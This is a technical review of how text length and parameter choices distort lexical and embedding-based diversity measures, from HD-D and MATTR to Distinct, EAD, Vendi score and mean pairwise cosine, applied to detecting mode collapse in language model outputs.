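HD-D, MATTR and MTLD avoid the first problem by reducing every text to a common size, but the researcher has to choose that size. Bestgen calls this the second half of a "twofold length problem". He calculated HD-D and MATTR with ten sample or window sizes, and MTLD with ten thresholds from 0.66 to 0.75. He compared the results using a version of the ICC that ignores shifts common to all texts, since TTR is bound to fall in larger samples. Even so, the highest ICCs barely exceeded 0.90. Some essays scored as more diverse than others at one setting and less diverse at another.

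For HD-D, the reason is that larger samples give rare words more influence, which also made the two ten-word texts in the previous section swap ranks. In a text of 300 words, a word that occurs 20 times has about a 98% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, so a larger sample can hardly raise that chance. A word that occurs once has a 17% chance in a sample of 50 and a 50% chance in a sample of 150. For MATTR, the reason is that a larger window includes repetitions that are farther apart.

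To see how much this matters in practice, Bestgen correlated the scores with ratings of essay quality. In the Asian learners' essays, the correlation for HD-D ranged from 0.285 with samples of 24 words to 0.342 with samples of 216. In the European learners' essays, it ranged from 0.480 to 0.515. Neither difference was statistically significant. The correlation for MTLD varied more in the Asian learners' essays, from 0.242 to 0.320, and that difference was significant.

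The choice can still affect which index looks better. In the Asian learners' essays, MATTR beat HD-D at 24 words (0.390 against 0.285), but both scored 0.341 at 240 words. Essay quality is also an indirect standard. Bestgen repeats Jarvis's warning that an index can predict proficiency for reasons unrelated to lexical diversity. For example, if better writers also write more, an index that rises with length will predict quality partly by measuring length.

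Bestgen suggests calculating HD-D at several sample sizes and checking that the conclusions hold. He recommends the largest possible sample, which is the length of the shortest text, if rare words matter as much as common ones. He recommends a sample size of 42 for comparison with earlier studies.

### Short texts and fixed-length extracts

Every index that uses samples has a minimum text length. HD-D with samples of 42 words cannot score a text of 40, and MATTR with a 50-word window needs at least 50. A text just above the minimum may still get an unstable score. Rie Koizumi and Yo In'nami investigated this in 2012 with texts of fewer than 200 words, and Fred Zenker and Kristopher Kyle did so in 2021 with 4,542 essays by Asian learners of English. As Kyle and colleagues describe it, the 2021 study divided the essays into sections of 50 to 200 words, in steps of five. Of nine indices, MATTR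 was the most reliable across these lengths, while TTR, Guiraud's R and Herdan's C were the least reliable and depended strongly on length.

Bestgen is sceptical of rules that reserve particular indices for particular text lengths, because later studies have often contradicted such rules. Zenker and Kyle also used sections of texts, so his objection to cut-up texts may apply to their ranking of the better indices. The objection doesn't make TTR acceptable, because TTR failed all four of Bestgen's own tests.

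Taking an extract of the same length from every text also avoids the problem. Jeanine Treffers-Daller and colleagues did this in 2018, using a section from the middle of each essay. According to *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024), they found that the plain number of types distinguished proficiency levels slightly better than TTR and Guiraud's R, and all three did better than more complex indices.

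It makes sense that simple counts work well once length is constant, since the complex formulas exist mainly to correct for length. The small advantage of the plain count over TTR and R is harder to explain. If every extract has the same number of words, TTR and R both divide the number of types by a constant, so all three measures must rank the texts identically. The advantage must therefore come from some detail of the study rather than from the vocabulary. *Back to basics: Too simple to be true* is a reply to the study.

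Fixed extracts also discard most of a long text. The middle 200 words of a 2,000-word story contain neither its opening nor its ending, where a model might use the same formulas every time.

### Tests against human judgement

An index can be stable and still measure something other than what readers mean by varied vocabulary. Jarvis argued in 2017 that researchers should ground lexical diversity in human judgements. *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (2021), which he wrote with Kyle and Scott Crossley, compared indices with direct ratings of diversity.

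The strongest predictor was abundance, roughly the number of different words in a text. The next strongest were volume (the amount of text) and variety (how little the text repeats itself). Abundance and variety together explained 74% of the variation in the ratings.

Abundance normally grows with length, so raters seem to treat a longer text with more different words as more diverse. HD-D and MATTR remove this effect. It is reasonable to want a measure to agree with human raters and to be independent of length, but no single number can fully do both. The same conflict arises with model outputs. A 1,000-word answer may offer more ideas than a 200-word one, and a reader would value that, but someone who wants to know whether post-training narrowed a model's range needs to separate the extra ideas from the extra length.

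### Five continuations against five paraphrases

All these tests concern diversity within a single text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) built an influential early benchmark for measures of diversity across outputs. They reasoned that researchers can test a diversity measure by creating sets of texts whose diversity is already known.

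Crowdworkers read a context, such as the first four sentences of a story, and wrote five continuations, trying to make them differ as much as possible in content and structure. Each worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its content. The continuations therefore have high content diversity, while the paraphrases have low content diversity. In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The varied answers include "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", and the paraphrases include "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

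Tevet and Berant collected 200 such sets for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. For each measure, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set. These are the resulting accuracies, with 0.50 as the level of guessing:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
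| Sentence embeddings (mean pairwise cosine) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Human ratings of the whole set | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Embeddings did much better than counts of word sequences, and nearly as well as human raters on the replies. Tevet and Berant also report rank correlations, such as 0.85 for human ratings of story endings. These correlations are stronger than they look, because the sets have only two possible labels and even perfect separation would give about 0.87.

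Another of their tests used model-generated text and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The order reversed in this test. On prompt completions, distinct word sequences had a rank correlation of 0.91 with temperature, against 0.79 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes the form of a text, not its content. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the temperature test does not hold word variety constant, so its low-diversity sets can be repetitive in both wording and meaning. A measure can therefore do well on the test by detecting only the repeated wording.

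Tevet and Berant then built a larger benchmark, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets. They selected half of these sets, which they call McDiv nuggets, so that counts of distinct word sequences did not correlate with the label. A measure can succeed on those sets only by using something other than surface wording.

### How that construction can mislead

The workers did not choose at random which of their own answers to paraphrase. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, noticed the effect while testing a measure based on a language model's probabilities. They examined the first response in 200 of the story-ending sets, before the model had processed any others. Diversity cannot affect a single response, so these first responses should have looked alike in both kinds of set.

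The low-diversity responses were less predictable, however, at 1.15 bits per byte compared with 0.98 for the high-diversity responses. (A byte is about one letter of English text, and more bits mean the model gave the text a lower probability.) Workers had tended to paraphrase specific, dramatic endings. In one low-diversity set, a basketball story ends with "He scored winner", while a typical response in a high-diversity set has a restaurant owner firing a careless cook. A measure that is sensitive to how unusual each text is can therefore score better or worse on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to diversity.

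The high-diversity responses were also slightly longer, averaging 53 bytes against 47 for the low-diversity ones. Khoriaty and colleagues compared responses of similar length and found that the gap in predictability persisted in most groups, disappearing only among the longest responses (80 to 120 bytes). Length therefore does not explain this confounder, but it could still affect measures tested on the benchmark.

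The benchmark's responses are only about ten words long, so it doesn't include texts like 1,000-word stories, which can share a plot but differ in every sentence. Five paraphrases of one sentence are also a much more obvious kind of repetition than the shared plot of the clockmaker and botanist stories. A measure could score the paraphrases as similar and still score those two stories as different.

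### NoveltyBench and its classifier

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent.

The researchers applied this definition by hand to 1,100 pairs of model answers, using 1,000 pairs to train a classifier and the other 100 to test it. To score a model, they collect ten answers to a prompt and sort them one at a time. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score is the number of groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups per ten answers, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74.

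The classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to an appendix. Both give the same F1 score (0.811), which accounts for missed matches and false ones. Either agreement figure is very uncertain because the test used only 100 pairs. A result of 79%, for example, is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%.

Errors also accumulate, because each answer may go through several comparisons. Suppose the classifier were wrong in 20% of comparisons, at random. A fully collapsed model, with ten equivalent answers, would then score about 2.0 instead of 1. A model with ten different answers would score about 5.5 instead of 10, because each new answer has several chances to match an old one by mistake. Llama 3.2 1B scored above 5.5, so real errors must follow a different pattern. They are probably rarer on easy pairs, such as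 two different numbers. Still, the example shows that a classifier with 79% accuracy on pairs won't necessarily count groups with 79% accuracy.

Khoriaty and colleagues point out that when researchers validate another measure against NoveltyBench's labels, agreement may show only that two model-based scores agree.

A classifier also needs examples of the kind of text it will judge. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports training a separate classifier for mathematics, because the original covered only tasks without checkable answers. The new classifier learned from solutions by eight models and reached 89% accuracy on 200 test examples.

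Zhang and colleagues treat differences in length, style and tone as superficial, so their classifier should in principle ignore them, but they do not report testing whether it does. The definition may also depend on length. A user who has read a 100-word travel plan would probably benefit from a 1,000-word plan with the same stops and more detail, but a user who has read the long plan would gain little from the short one. Two long plans are likely to differ in at least some useful detail, so the classifier could find more groups among long answers even if the model has no wider range of ideas.

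### A suite of measures for whole collections

*Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* (Ghods, Liu and colleagues) compared human and model stories using measures of vocabulary, grammar, sentiment and meaning. The paper was a class project, and according to a note on it, the results mainly expose flaws in the measures, which makes it more useful as a test of them.

The team collected 100 writing prompts from Reddit, each with up to ten human stories, and 100 separate short stories. Models answered the prompts from scratch but received the first half of each short story to continue. Measured with embeddings, model stories varied less than human ones on the prompts, but the human and model distributions overlapped completely on the continued stories. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether half a story was enough to restore variety or the embeddings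 did not capture the remaining sameness.

Because diversity measures depend on length, they kept only human stories of 500 to 2,000 words. That fourfold range is still wide enough to shift TTR considerably. One of their embedding models also processed only the first 256 tokens of a text, and two others only the first 512, so for most of these stories the score reflected the opening more than the plot.

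In another experiment, the team asked GPT-4o to summarise the short stories as key points and counted clusters of similar points. The number of clusters varied widely with the settings of the clustering method, and neither humans nor models consistently had more. This is another form of Bestgen's second problem. A study that reported only one setting could have found a clear difference between humans and models, or none.

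### Which linguistic tests are missing

| Work | Same content at different lengths | Effect of settings | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestgen, on word variety | Yes, four tests | Yes | Ratings of essay quality, not of diversity |
| Tevet and Berant | No, responses of about one sentence | Not for the measures of meaning | Yes, ten ratings per set |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Not for the number of groups | Yes, 100 test pairs |
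| Ghods and colleagues | No, only a filter on length | Yes, cluster counts unstable | No, only planned |

The semantic measures have been checked against human judgement more directly than Bestgen's indices were in his review, but none of the three studies tests whether the measures change with length. Bestgen's best method would be hard to apply to them. Every fourth word of a story still gives a usable sample of its vocabulary, but no reader or embedding model could recover the plot from it. Cutting stories into pieces keeps the sentences readable, but the original objection then applies again, because the first quarter of a story contains only the first quarter of its plot.

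Bestgen suggests that future studies instead have the same people write complete texts of different lengths on the same topic. This is easy to do with language models. For each of 50 prompts, a researcher could prepare 16 different plots and have a model write each one at 200, 500 and 1,000 words. A measure that is independent of length should give each set of 16 stories about the same score at all three lengths, and the ICC would show how closely the scores agree. To test whether the measure can still recognise collapse, the researcher could add sets in which all 16 stories share one plot, written at the same three lengths. Human readers would also need to compare the stories, because a model might pad all its longer versions with the same kinds of scene, which would make them genuinely more alike.

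## What goes wrong when repeated words and phrases are counted across model outputs?

Researchers who want a quick measure of diversity usually pool a model's outputs and count repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For example, "the old stone bridge" is a 4-gram. Counting n-grams takes little compute and needs no embedding model or human judge, but it has the same length problem that linguists found in single texts.

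### Five scores and how length enters each

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the pool divided by the number of all n-grams:

Distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Distinct-1 is computed on single words, so it is the type-token ratio of the pooled text. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Davidson, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) rejected Distinct for this reason and used MTLD instead, but *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) still reports uncorrected Distinct-1 as a measure of vocabulary richness across a model's reasoning outputs.

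N-gram diversity adds the scores from Distinct-1 to Distinct-4. Longer sequences repeat less often than single words, but their Distinct scores also fall as the pool of text grows. Full news articles scored lower on n-gram diversity than their own first three sentences.

BLEU scores a machine translation by the share of its sequences of one to four words (n-grams) that also occur in a human translation. Self-BLEU scores each output against the other outputs in the same way and averages the results, so a higher value means less diversity. Longer outputs provide more n-grams to match against but also contain more n-grams to be matched, so length has no simple effect on the score. The number of outputs can matter more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares each output with all the others at once, so every extra output adds possible matches.

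Self-repetition counts 4-grams that recur in other outputs. With Nᵢ for the number of other outputs that contain the i-th 4-gram of an output, that output's score is

self-repetition = log(Σ Nᵢ + 1)

and the final figure is the average over all outputs. Nothing in the formula divides by length, so a longer output has more 4-grams to add to the sum. The number of outputs matters too. One stock 4-gram that appears in every output gives a score of log 16, or 2.8, in a set of 16 and log 500, or 6.2, in a set of 500.

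The compression ratio is the size of the pooled text divided by its size after compression, usually with the program gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. A longer pool contains more earlier text to point to, so the ratio tends to rise with length. But gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 English words. In a pool of 1,000-word stories, it can match a phrase only with the previous five or so stories, so reordering the stories may change the ratio.

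### A correction that assumes all words are equally common

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, tried to remove the effect of length from Distinct. Their Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD) divides the number of types by the number one would expect in a text of that length. With V for the number of types, N for the number of tokens and S for the size of the vocabulary,

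EAD = V / (S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^N])

The denominator is the expected number of types if the writer drew every word at random from the vocabulary, with equal probability. Liu and colleagues recommend S = 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT.

For a text of 500 tokens, the denominator is 496, which allows for only four repeats, but in real English "the" alone would account for about 29 repeats. For 2,000 tokens, the denominator is 1,936, so the correction is still only 3%.

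The earlier example of a writer whose vocabulary grows as N^0.75 shows what happens at greater lengths:

| Tokens in the pool | Types | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 106 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| 2,000 | 299 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| 16,000 | 1,423 | 0.089 | 0.114 |
| 64,000 | 4,024 | 0.063 | 0.150 |

EAD falls by 28% between 500 and 2,000 tokens, almost as much as Distinct-1. It reaches its lowest point near 17,000 tokens and then rises, because the denominator cannot exceed 30,522 while the writer keeps adding new words. If a model wrote 16 stories of 4,000 words each instead of 1,000, its EAD would rise by about a third with no change in its writing habits.

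Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities are an idealisation, and assume that the true expected number of types is roughly proportional to the number their formula gives. They tested this on sets of 2,000 utterances, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial distribution of words, and EAD stayed stable as the utterances got longer. But the formula for the artificial distribution gives nearly every word the same probability, so it meets the assumption almost by construction. Also, 2,000 utterances of ten words make a pool of 20,000 tokens, which is close to the flat part of the curve. On Twitter data, EAD fell as texts got longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the site's length limit. They advise checking how EAD behaves on the training data before using it.

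EAD also correlated better than Distinct with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems, with a rank correlation of 0.62 versus 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 versus 0.62 on the other. This is weak evidence about long outputs, since the systems' answers averaged only 8 to 11 tokens. Raters were also told to judge variety relative to length, as EAD tries to do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls EAD a "robust, length-independent measure".

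The formula becomes harder to apply to longer n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* raises the vocabulary size to the power n. With BERT's vocabulary, this gives about 930 million possible 2-grams, and a pool of 16,000 is expected to contain 15,999.9 different ones. The corrected score is therefore almost the same as plain Distinct-2. Karouzos and colleagues instead use the size of the model's own vocabulary for every n from 1 to 5 and cap the score at 1. Nearly all 5-grams in a pool are different, so the number of different 5-grams soon exceeds the expected number, and the gap widens as the pool grows. This is a reason to be cautious about the steep rise in word-sequence diversity in their stories, although they found that output length did not explain how their models ranked.

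### News summaries by six models

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares six models' summaries of the same 500 news articles. Higher scores for compression, self-repetition and self-BLEU mean less diversity, while higher values on the other three scores mean more.

| Model | Average words | Compression ratio | Self-repetition | Self-BLEU | N-gram diversity | MATTR | HD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
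| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 4.94 | 0.002 | 2.67 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 4.69 | 0.036 | 2.93 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 4.16 | 0.001 | 2.87 | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 4.47 | 0.047 | 3.03 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.45 | 3.61 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 3.91 | 0.001 | 3.12 | 0.853 | 0.891 |

Scores based on the ratio of types to tokens correlated strongly with length, while self-BLEU correlated only weakly. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and ranked as the least diverse on every score in the table except self-BLEU. The paper suggests length is the probable reason. Self-BLEU's weak correlation with length is less useful than it seems, because summaries of different articles rarely share a 4-gram and most of the values are close to zero.

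The compression ratio, n-gram diversity, MATTR and HD-D all rank the models in the same order, from most to least repetitive: StableLM, Llama-2, Mistral, FlanT5, StableBeluga and GPT-4. MATTR and HD-D use equal-sized windows or samples, so their rankings should have differed from the other two if length alone had produced the order. StableLM's wording therefore seems to be more repetitive even after a correction for length. The table does not show how much of its low n-gram diversity comes from length and how much from wording.

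On a second set of news articles, FlanT5's summaries averaged 20.9 words and the human-written ones 21.0, so length cannot explain the difference in their diversity scores. FlanT5 scored 2.74 on n-gram diversity against 3.21 for the human summaries, and 0.842 on HD-D against 0.888. Of the six models, FlanT5 wrote the shortest summaries and still had the lowest MATTR and HD-D.

The paper joins each model's outputs before calculating such scores, so these figures describe the pooled summaries. A 50-word window would cover two or three of FlanT5's short summaries but would usually fall inside a single StableLM summary. MATTR on a pool therefore mixes diversity within texts with diversity across outputs, in proportions that depend on summary length.

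In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) varied output length directly. They gave 100 creative-writing prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, first without a length limit and then with an instruction not to exceed the human author's word count, rounded up to the next ten.

| | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Compression ratio |
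|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 3.03 | 0.55 | 2.51 |
| Model, no limit | 2.87 | 1.89 | 2.77 |
| Model, human length | 3.08 | 0.52 | 2.57 |

Adding one instruction made a model go from looking less diverse than people to looking slightly more diverse than them on two of the three scores. The instruction may also change what the model writes, so the result does not describe the model's usual, longer answers.

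### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to cut every text to the same length. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) does this before calculating the type-token ratio. In the news comparison, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cuts all summaries of an article to the length of the shortest. The models' self-repetition scores ranged from 3.61 to 4.94 before the cut and from 2.76 to 2.88 after it.

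Truncation also changed the ranking. Llama-2's compression ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96 while every other model's fell, making it the most repetitive model by that measure. A stock opening phrase would explain this, because truncation keeps the opening and removes the more varied text after it. Self-BLEU for Mistral and StableBeluga dropped to zero, which suggests that their repeated phrases came after the cut and that truncation can hide collapse as well as exaggerate it.

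If a new model writes shorter answers than all the others, researchers must cut every text again to match and recalculate every score. They cannot do this if the earlier outputs are no longer available.

Drawing a fixed number of n-grams at random avoids discarding the endings of outputs. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) draws 40,000 n-grams from each model's pooled outputs and calculates the share that are distinct, for single words, 2-grams and 3-grams. For single words, this share is a one-draw estimate of the value HD-D calculates exactly for a sample of that size. The paper avoids moving windows, which miss repetitions that are far apart. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) averages ten samples of 20,000 tokens, so its result depends less on any single sample.

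This method needs a large pool of text. Sixteen stories of 1,000 words each would not fill even one of those 20,000-token samples. The method also does not correct for the number of outputs.

Another approach is to compare each text only with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) groups 800,000 model-written stories by word count and divides each group into ten equal bands by diversity. A new story gets the number of the band it falls into. The method works with any diversity score, but it requires many comparable texts and rates each story separately.

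Length bias is more harmful when developers train a model on a diversity score. Deshpande and colleagues reproduced an existing method that builds training pairs by marking the more diverse of two stories as preferred. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When they required the two stories to differ by at most five words in length, the average gap shrank to about one word. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead adds a penalty during training that keeps the average length stable, because scores from model judges cannot be reliably corrected for length afterwards. It also notes that variation in length can be a desirable form of diversity.

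### Varied essays can still resemble each other

A correct adjustment for length does not turn a measure of vocabulary into a measure of mode collapse. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, collected 120 essays from four ChatGPT models and 240 from people. All of them answered the same question, whether it is better to know many subjects or to specialise in one. The study measured six dimensions of lexical diversity in each essay:

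| Dimension | What it measures | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of words | 466 | 273 |
| Abundance | Number of different words | 249 | 131 |
| Variety | Different words per 50-word window (MATTR) | 43.0 | 38.5 |
| Evenness | How evenly the text uses its different words | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Disparity | How far words share meanings | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Dispersion | Repeats within 20 words of each other; lower is more diverse | 6.9 | 16.4 |

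Kendro and colleagues conclude that the models' essays were more diverse on all six dimensions. Those essays were also longer, which inflates abundance but should have little effect on MATTR. GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest essays of the four models, averaging 350 words, yet its MATTR of 44.2 was higher than GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's.

All six measures describe one essay at a time, so a model that returned the same essay 30 times would have the same average MATTR as if it had returned it once. The standard deviation of MATTR was 0.6 to 0.8 among the 30 essays from each model, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 in each group of 30 human writers. This is a hint of uniformity, but only in vocabulary diversity, and it does not show whether a model's essays made the same arguments.

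A model can use many different words in one answer and reuse most of them in the next. Pooling the texts reveals some of this repetition. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as more text was added, the combined vocabulary of human-written texts grew much faster than that of model-written texts.

Even pooled counts miss paraphrases. The two short stories about the clockmaker and the botanist have the same plot but share no 2-grams, so their Distinct-2 is 1, the maximum, and their self-repetition is 0. A model could improve its scores by retelling the same story with different synonyms each time.

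The same gap between words and meaning appears in larger samples. Guo and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on story writing. Instruction tuning raised lexical diversity but lowered diversity of grammar and meaning. They drew equal numbers of n-grams, so the lexical gain is not an arithmetical effect of length. Across their tasks and models, lexical and semantic diversity were almost uncorrelated (−0.14).

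*Spoiler Alert* (2026) had models predict 100 endings for each story. Six model conditions had nearly identical lexical diversity but differed widely in how often the predicted events departed from the true ending. The study compared the predictions with the true ending rather than with each other, but it shows that similar lexical diversity can accompany very different plots.

A motif that recurs across many outputs may also make up only a small share of the words counted. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports lighthouses in half of 20,000 model-written stories. If every story had 500 words and those with a lighthouse used the word once, "lighthouse" would make up only 0.1% of all the words.

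Comparing the stories themselves does detect this kind of sameness. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used human judgements and three automatic methods to compare the narratives of ten models with those of people writing from Reddit prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature readily increases the variety of words, but it did little to make the narratives more different.

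## Do embedding measures avoid the length problem?

Embeddings can detect a shared plot that n-gram counts miss, but a text's length also affects its embedding. The size of the effect depends on the texts and on the encoder, the model that turns each text into a vector.

### What mean pairwise cosine responds to

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) list 21 embedding-based diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They identify mean pairwise distance (1 minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity) as the most common.

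A short calculation shows what drives the mean cosine. Scale n embeddings to length 1, so that the cosine of any two is simply their dot product, and write m for the average of all n vectors. The squared length of their sum consists of n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of two different vectors:

n²|m|² = n + n(n − 1) × mean pairwise cosine

Rearranging gives

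mean pairwise cosine = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

If |m|², the squared length of the average vector, is 0.5, the mean cosine is 0.467 for 16 texts and 0.4998 for 3,000 texts. In a large set, the mean cosine is therefore almost equal to |m|².

Averaging embeddings tends to cancel out the differences between texts and keep what they share, which may be a plot, the language, the subject, the format or the length. If every embedding contains the same component with a squared norm of 0.4, and the texts differ only in other directions, the score cannot fall much below 0.4 however varied the plots are.

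### Anisotropy

Many encoders give all texts a large common component, so their embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures anisotropy in word vectors as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, and subtracts that average as a baseline. Without the baseline, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word would look high even if random words averaged 0.99. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traces much of the problem to a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate the cosine.

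The baseline differs greatly between encoders. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) embedded the same sentences with three widely used encoders. The mean pairwise distance settled at about 0.8 for all-mpnet, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.2 for e5-large, although the three perform comparably in practical tasks. A cosine similarity of 0.8, the threshold in the *Artificial Hivemind* comparison, would therefore be unusually high for two sentences under all-mpnet but ordinary under e5-large.

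### Why long texts look alike

The common component tends to vary with text length, so anisotropy is more than a matter of scale. The embeddings of longer texts tend to lie closer together, an effect known as length-induced embedding collapse. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) had already described how lengthening a document can shift its embedding, even in encoders trained by comparing similar and dissimilar texts.

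One explanation is attention, which transformer models use to combine information from different tokens. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, which smooths out differences much as a low-pass filter removes rapid changes from a sound. On this account, longer inputs strengthen the smoothing, and after many layers the vectors retain little except what the tokens have in common.

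Gao and colleagues dispute that this is the main cause. They point to pooling, the step that combines the vectors of a text into one, usually by averaging them. Take k sentence vectors of length 1, with an average cosine distance of C between them. The average distance between the sentences and their pooled vector is then

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences, this distance is 0.26 if C is 0.5 and 0.47 if C is 0.8, so the pooled vector resembles the individual sentences less when they are more varied.

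Pooling also brings different texts closer to each other. Suppose single passages have an average cosine of S, and each text is the average of k passages drawn at random from the same large stock. The common component survives the averaging, while the squared length of the individual part shrinks to 1/k of its size. The expected cosine between two texts is then roughly

S / (S + (1 − S)/k)

With S = 0.1, the similarity between two texts is 0.53 if each has ten passages and 0.92 if each has 100. Real stories keep to a topic, so the rise should be smaller. But a story that moves through many scenes can still look more like other stories than one that stays in a single scene. This is a problem for measuring mode collapse, because greater diversity within each text can lower the measured diversity across texts.

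To separate length from content, Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences in three ways. They repeated each sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts, ten random sentences reduced the mean pairwise distance about three times as much as ten copies of one sentence. Following sentences had an intermediate effect. Repetition did little harm to search, since a sentence's nearest neighbour almost always stayed the same. With following or random sentences, it stayed the same about 70% of the time or less.

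Repetition brought the embeddings somewhat closer together, so the experiment does not rule out a contribution from attention. The formulas also treat a text's embedding as an average of sentence vectors, while a real encoder processes each sentence in context. Still, if shifting content is the main cause, matching two sets of texts on length may not be enough, because one set may cover more varied content in the same number of words.

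### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative to the pairwise average. Arrange the similarities between all n texts in an n × n table K, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. Divide the table by n and calculate its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ. These are non-negative and sum to 1, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is

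Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

This is the formula for the effective number, with eigenvalues in place of the shares of kinds. The Vendi score is 1 if the texts are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. If 85% of a model's stories were copies of one story and three unrelated stories made up 5% each, the score would be about 1.8, the same as in the earlier example of four plots.

The Vendi score distinguishes between highly diverse collections better than mean pairwise distance does. In a large collection, going from 20 to 40 equally common, unrelated plots raises the mean pairwise distance only from 0.95 to 0.975 but doubles the Vendi score. However, the score cannot exceed the number of texts, so comparisons need sets of equal size.

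The Vendi score does not remove the effect of length, because it is calculated from the same pairwise similarities as the mean cosine. When researchers compared the same online comments at ten words and at 150, one encoder's average cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In a set of 16 texts where every pair has the same cosine, that rise would lower the Vendi score from 8.0 to 5.2. Because both measures depend on the same similarities, Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between a Vendi score and a mean cosine from the same embeddings is not independent confirmation.

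In the benchmark by Su, Wegmann and colleagues, several measures did better than mean pairwise distance. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which adds up the entropy of each text's distances to the others. The benchmark varies the number of topics, how evenly texts are spread over them and how far apart the topics are, but not text length. Graph Entropy can also be hard to interpret. In their paper on *emb-diversity*, a software package for such measures, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 lines of news with 1,000 lines from four sources. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203, while Graph Entropy rose from 6,898 to 6,902. They used only lines of 201 to 300 characters in this test, so that long texts would not distort the results.

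### A change in online debate that was mostly a change in length

The most thorough test of the length effect is *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), which re-examined 6.06 million comments written on two political forums between 2019 and 2025. The study began as a check on Liu's earlier finding that comments by conservatives on Reddit became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, while comments by liberals changed much less.

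The original study averaged the token vectors of DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. Liu and Shu added two encoders trained for that purpose, BGE and mpnet. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random comments | Same comments, from 10 to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
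| BGE | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend |

DeBERTa's increase of 0.064 is about eight times the reported break of 0.0081 among conservatives. BGE moved even more in absolute terms, so training a model for sentence similarity does not guarantee protection against length effects.

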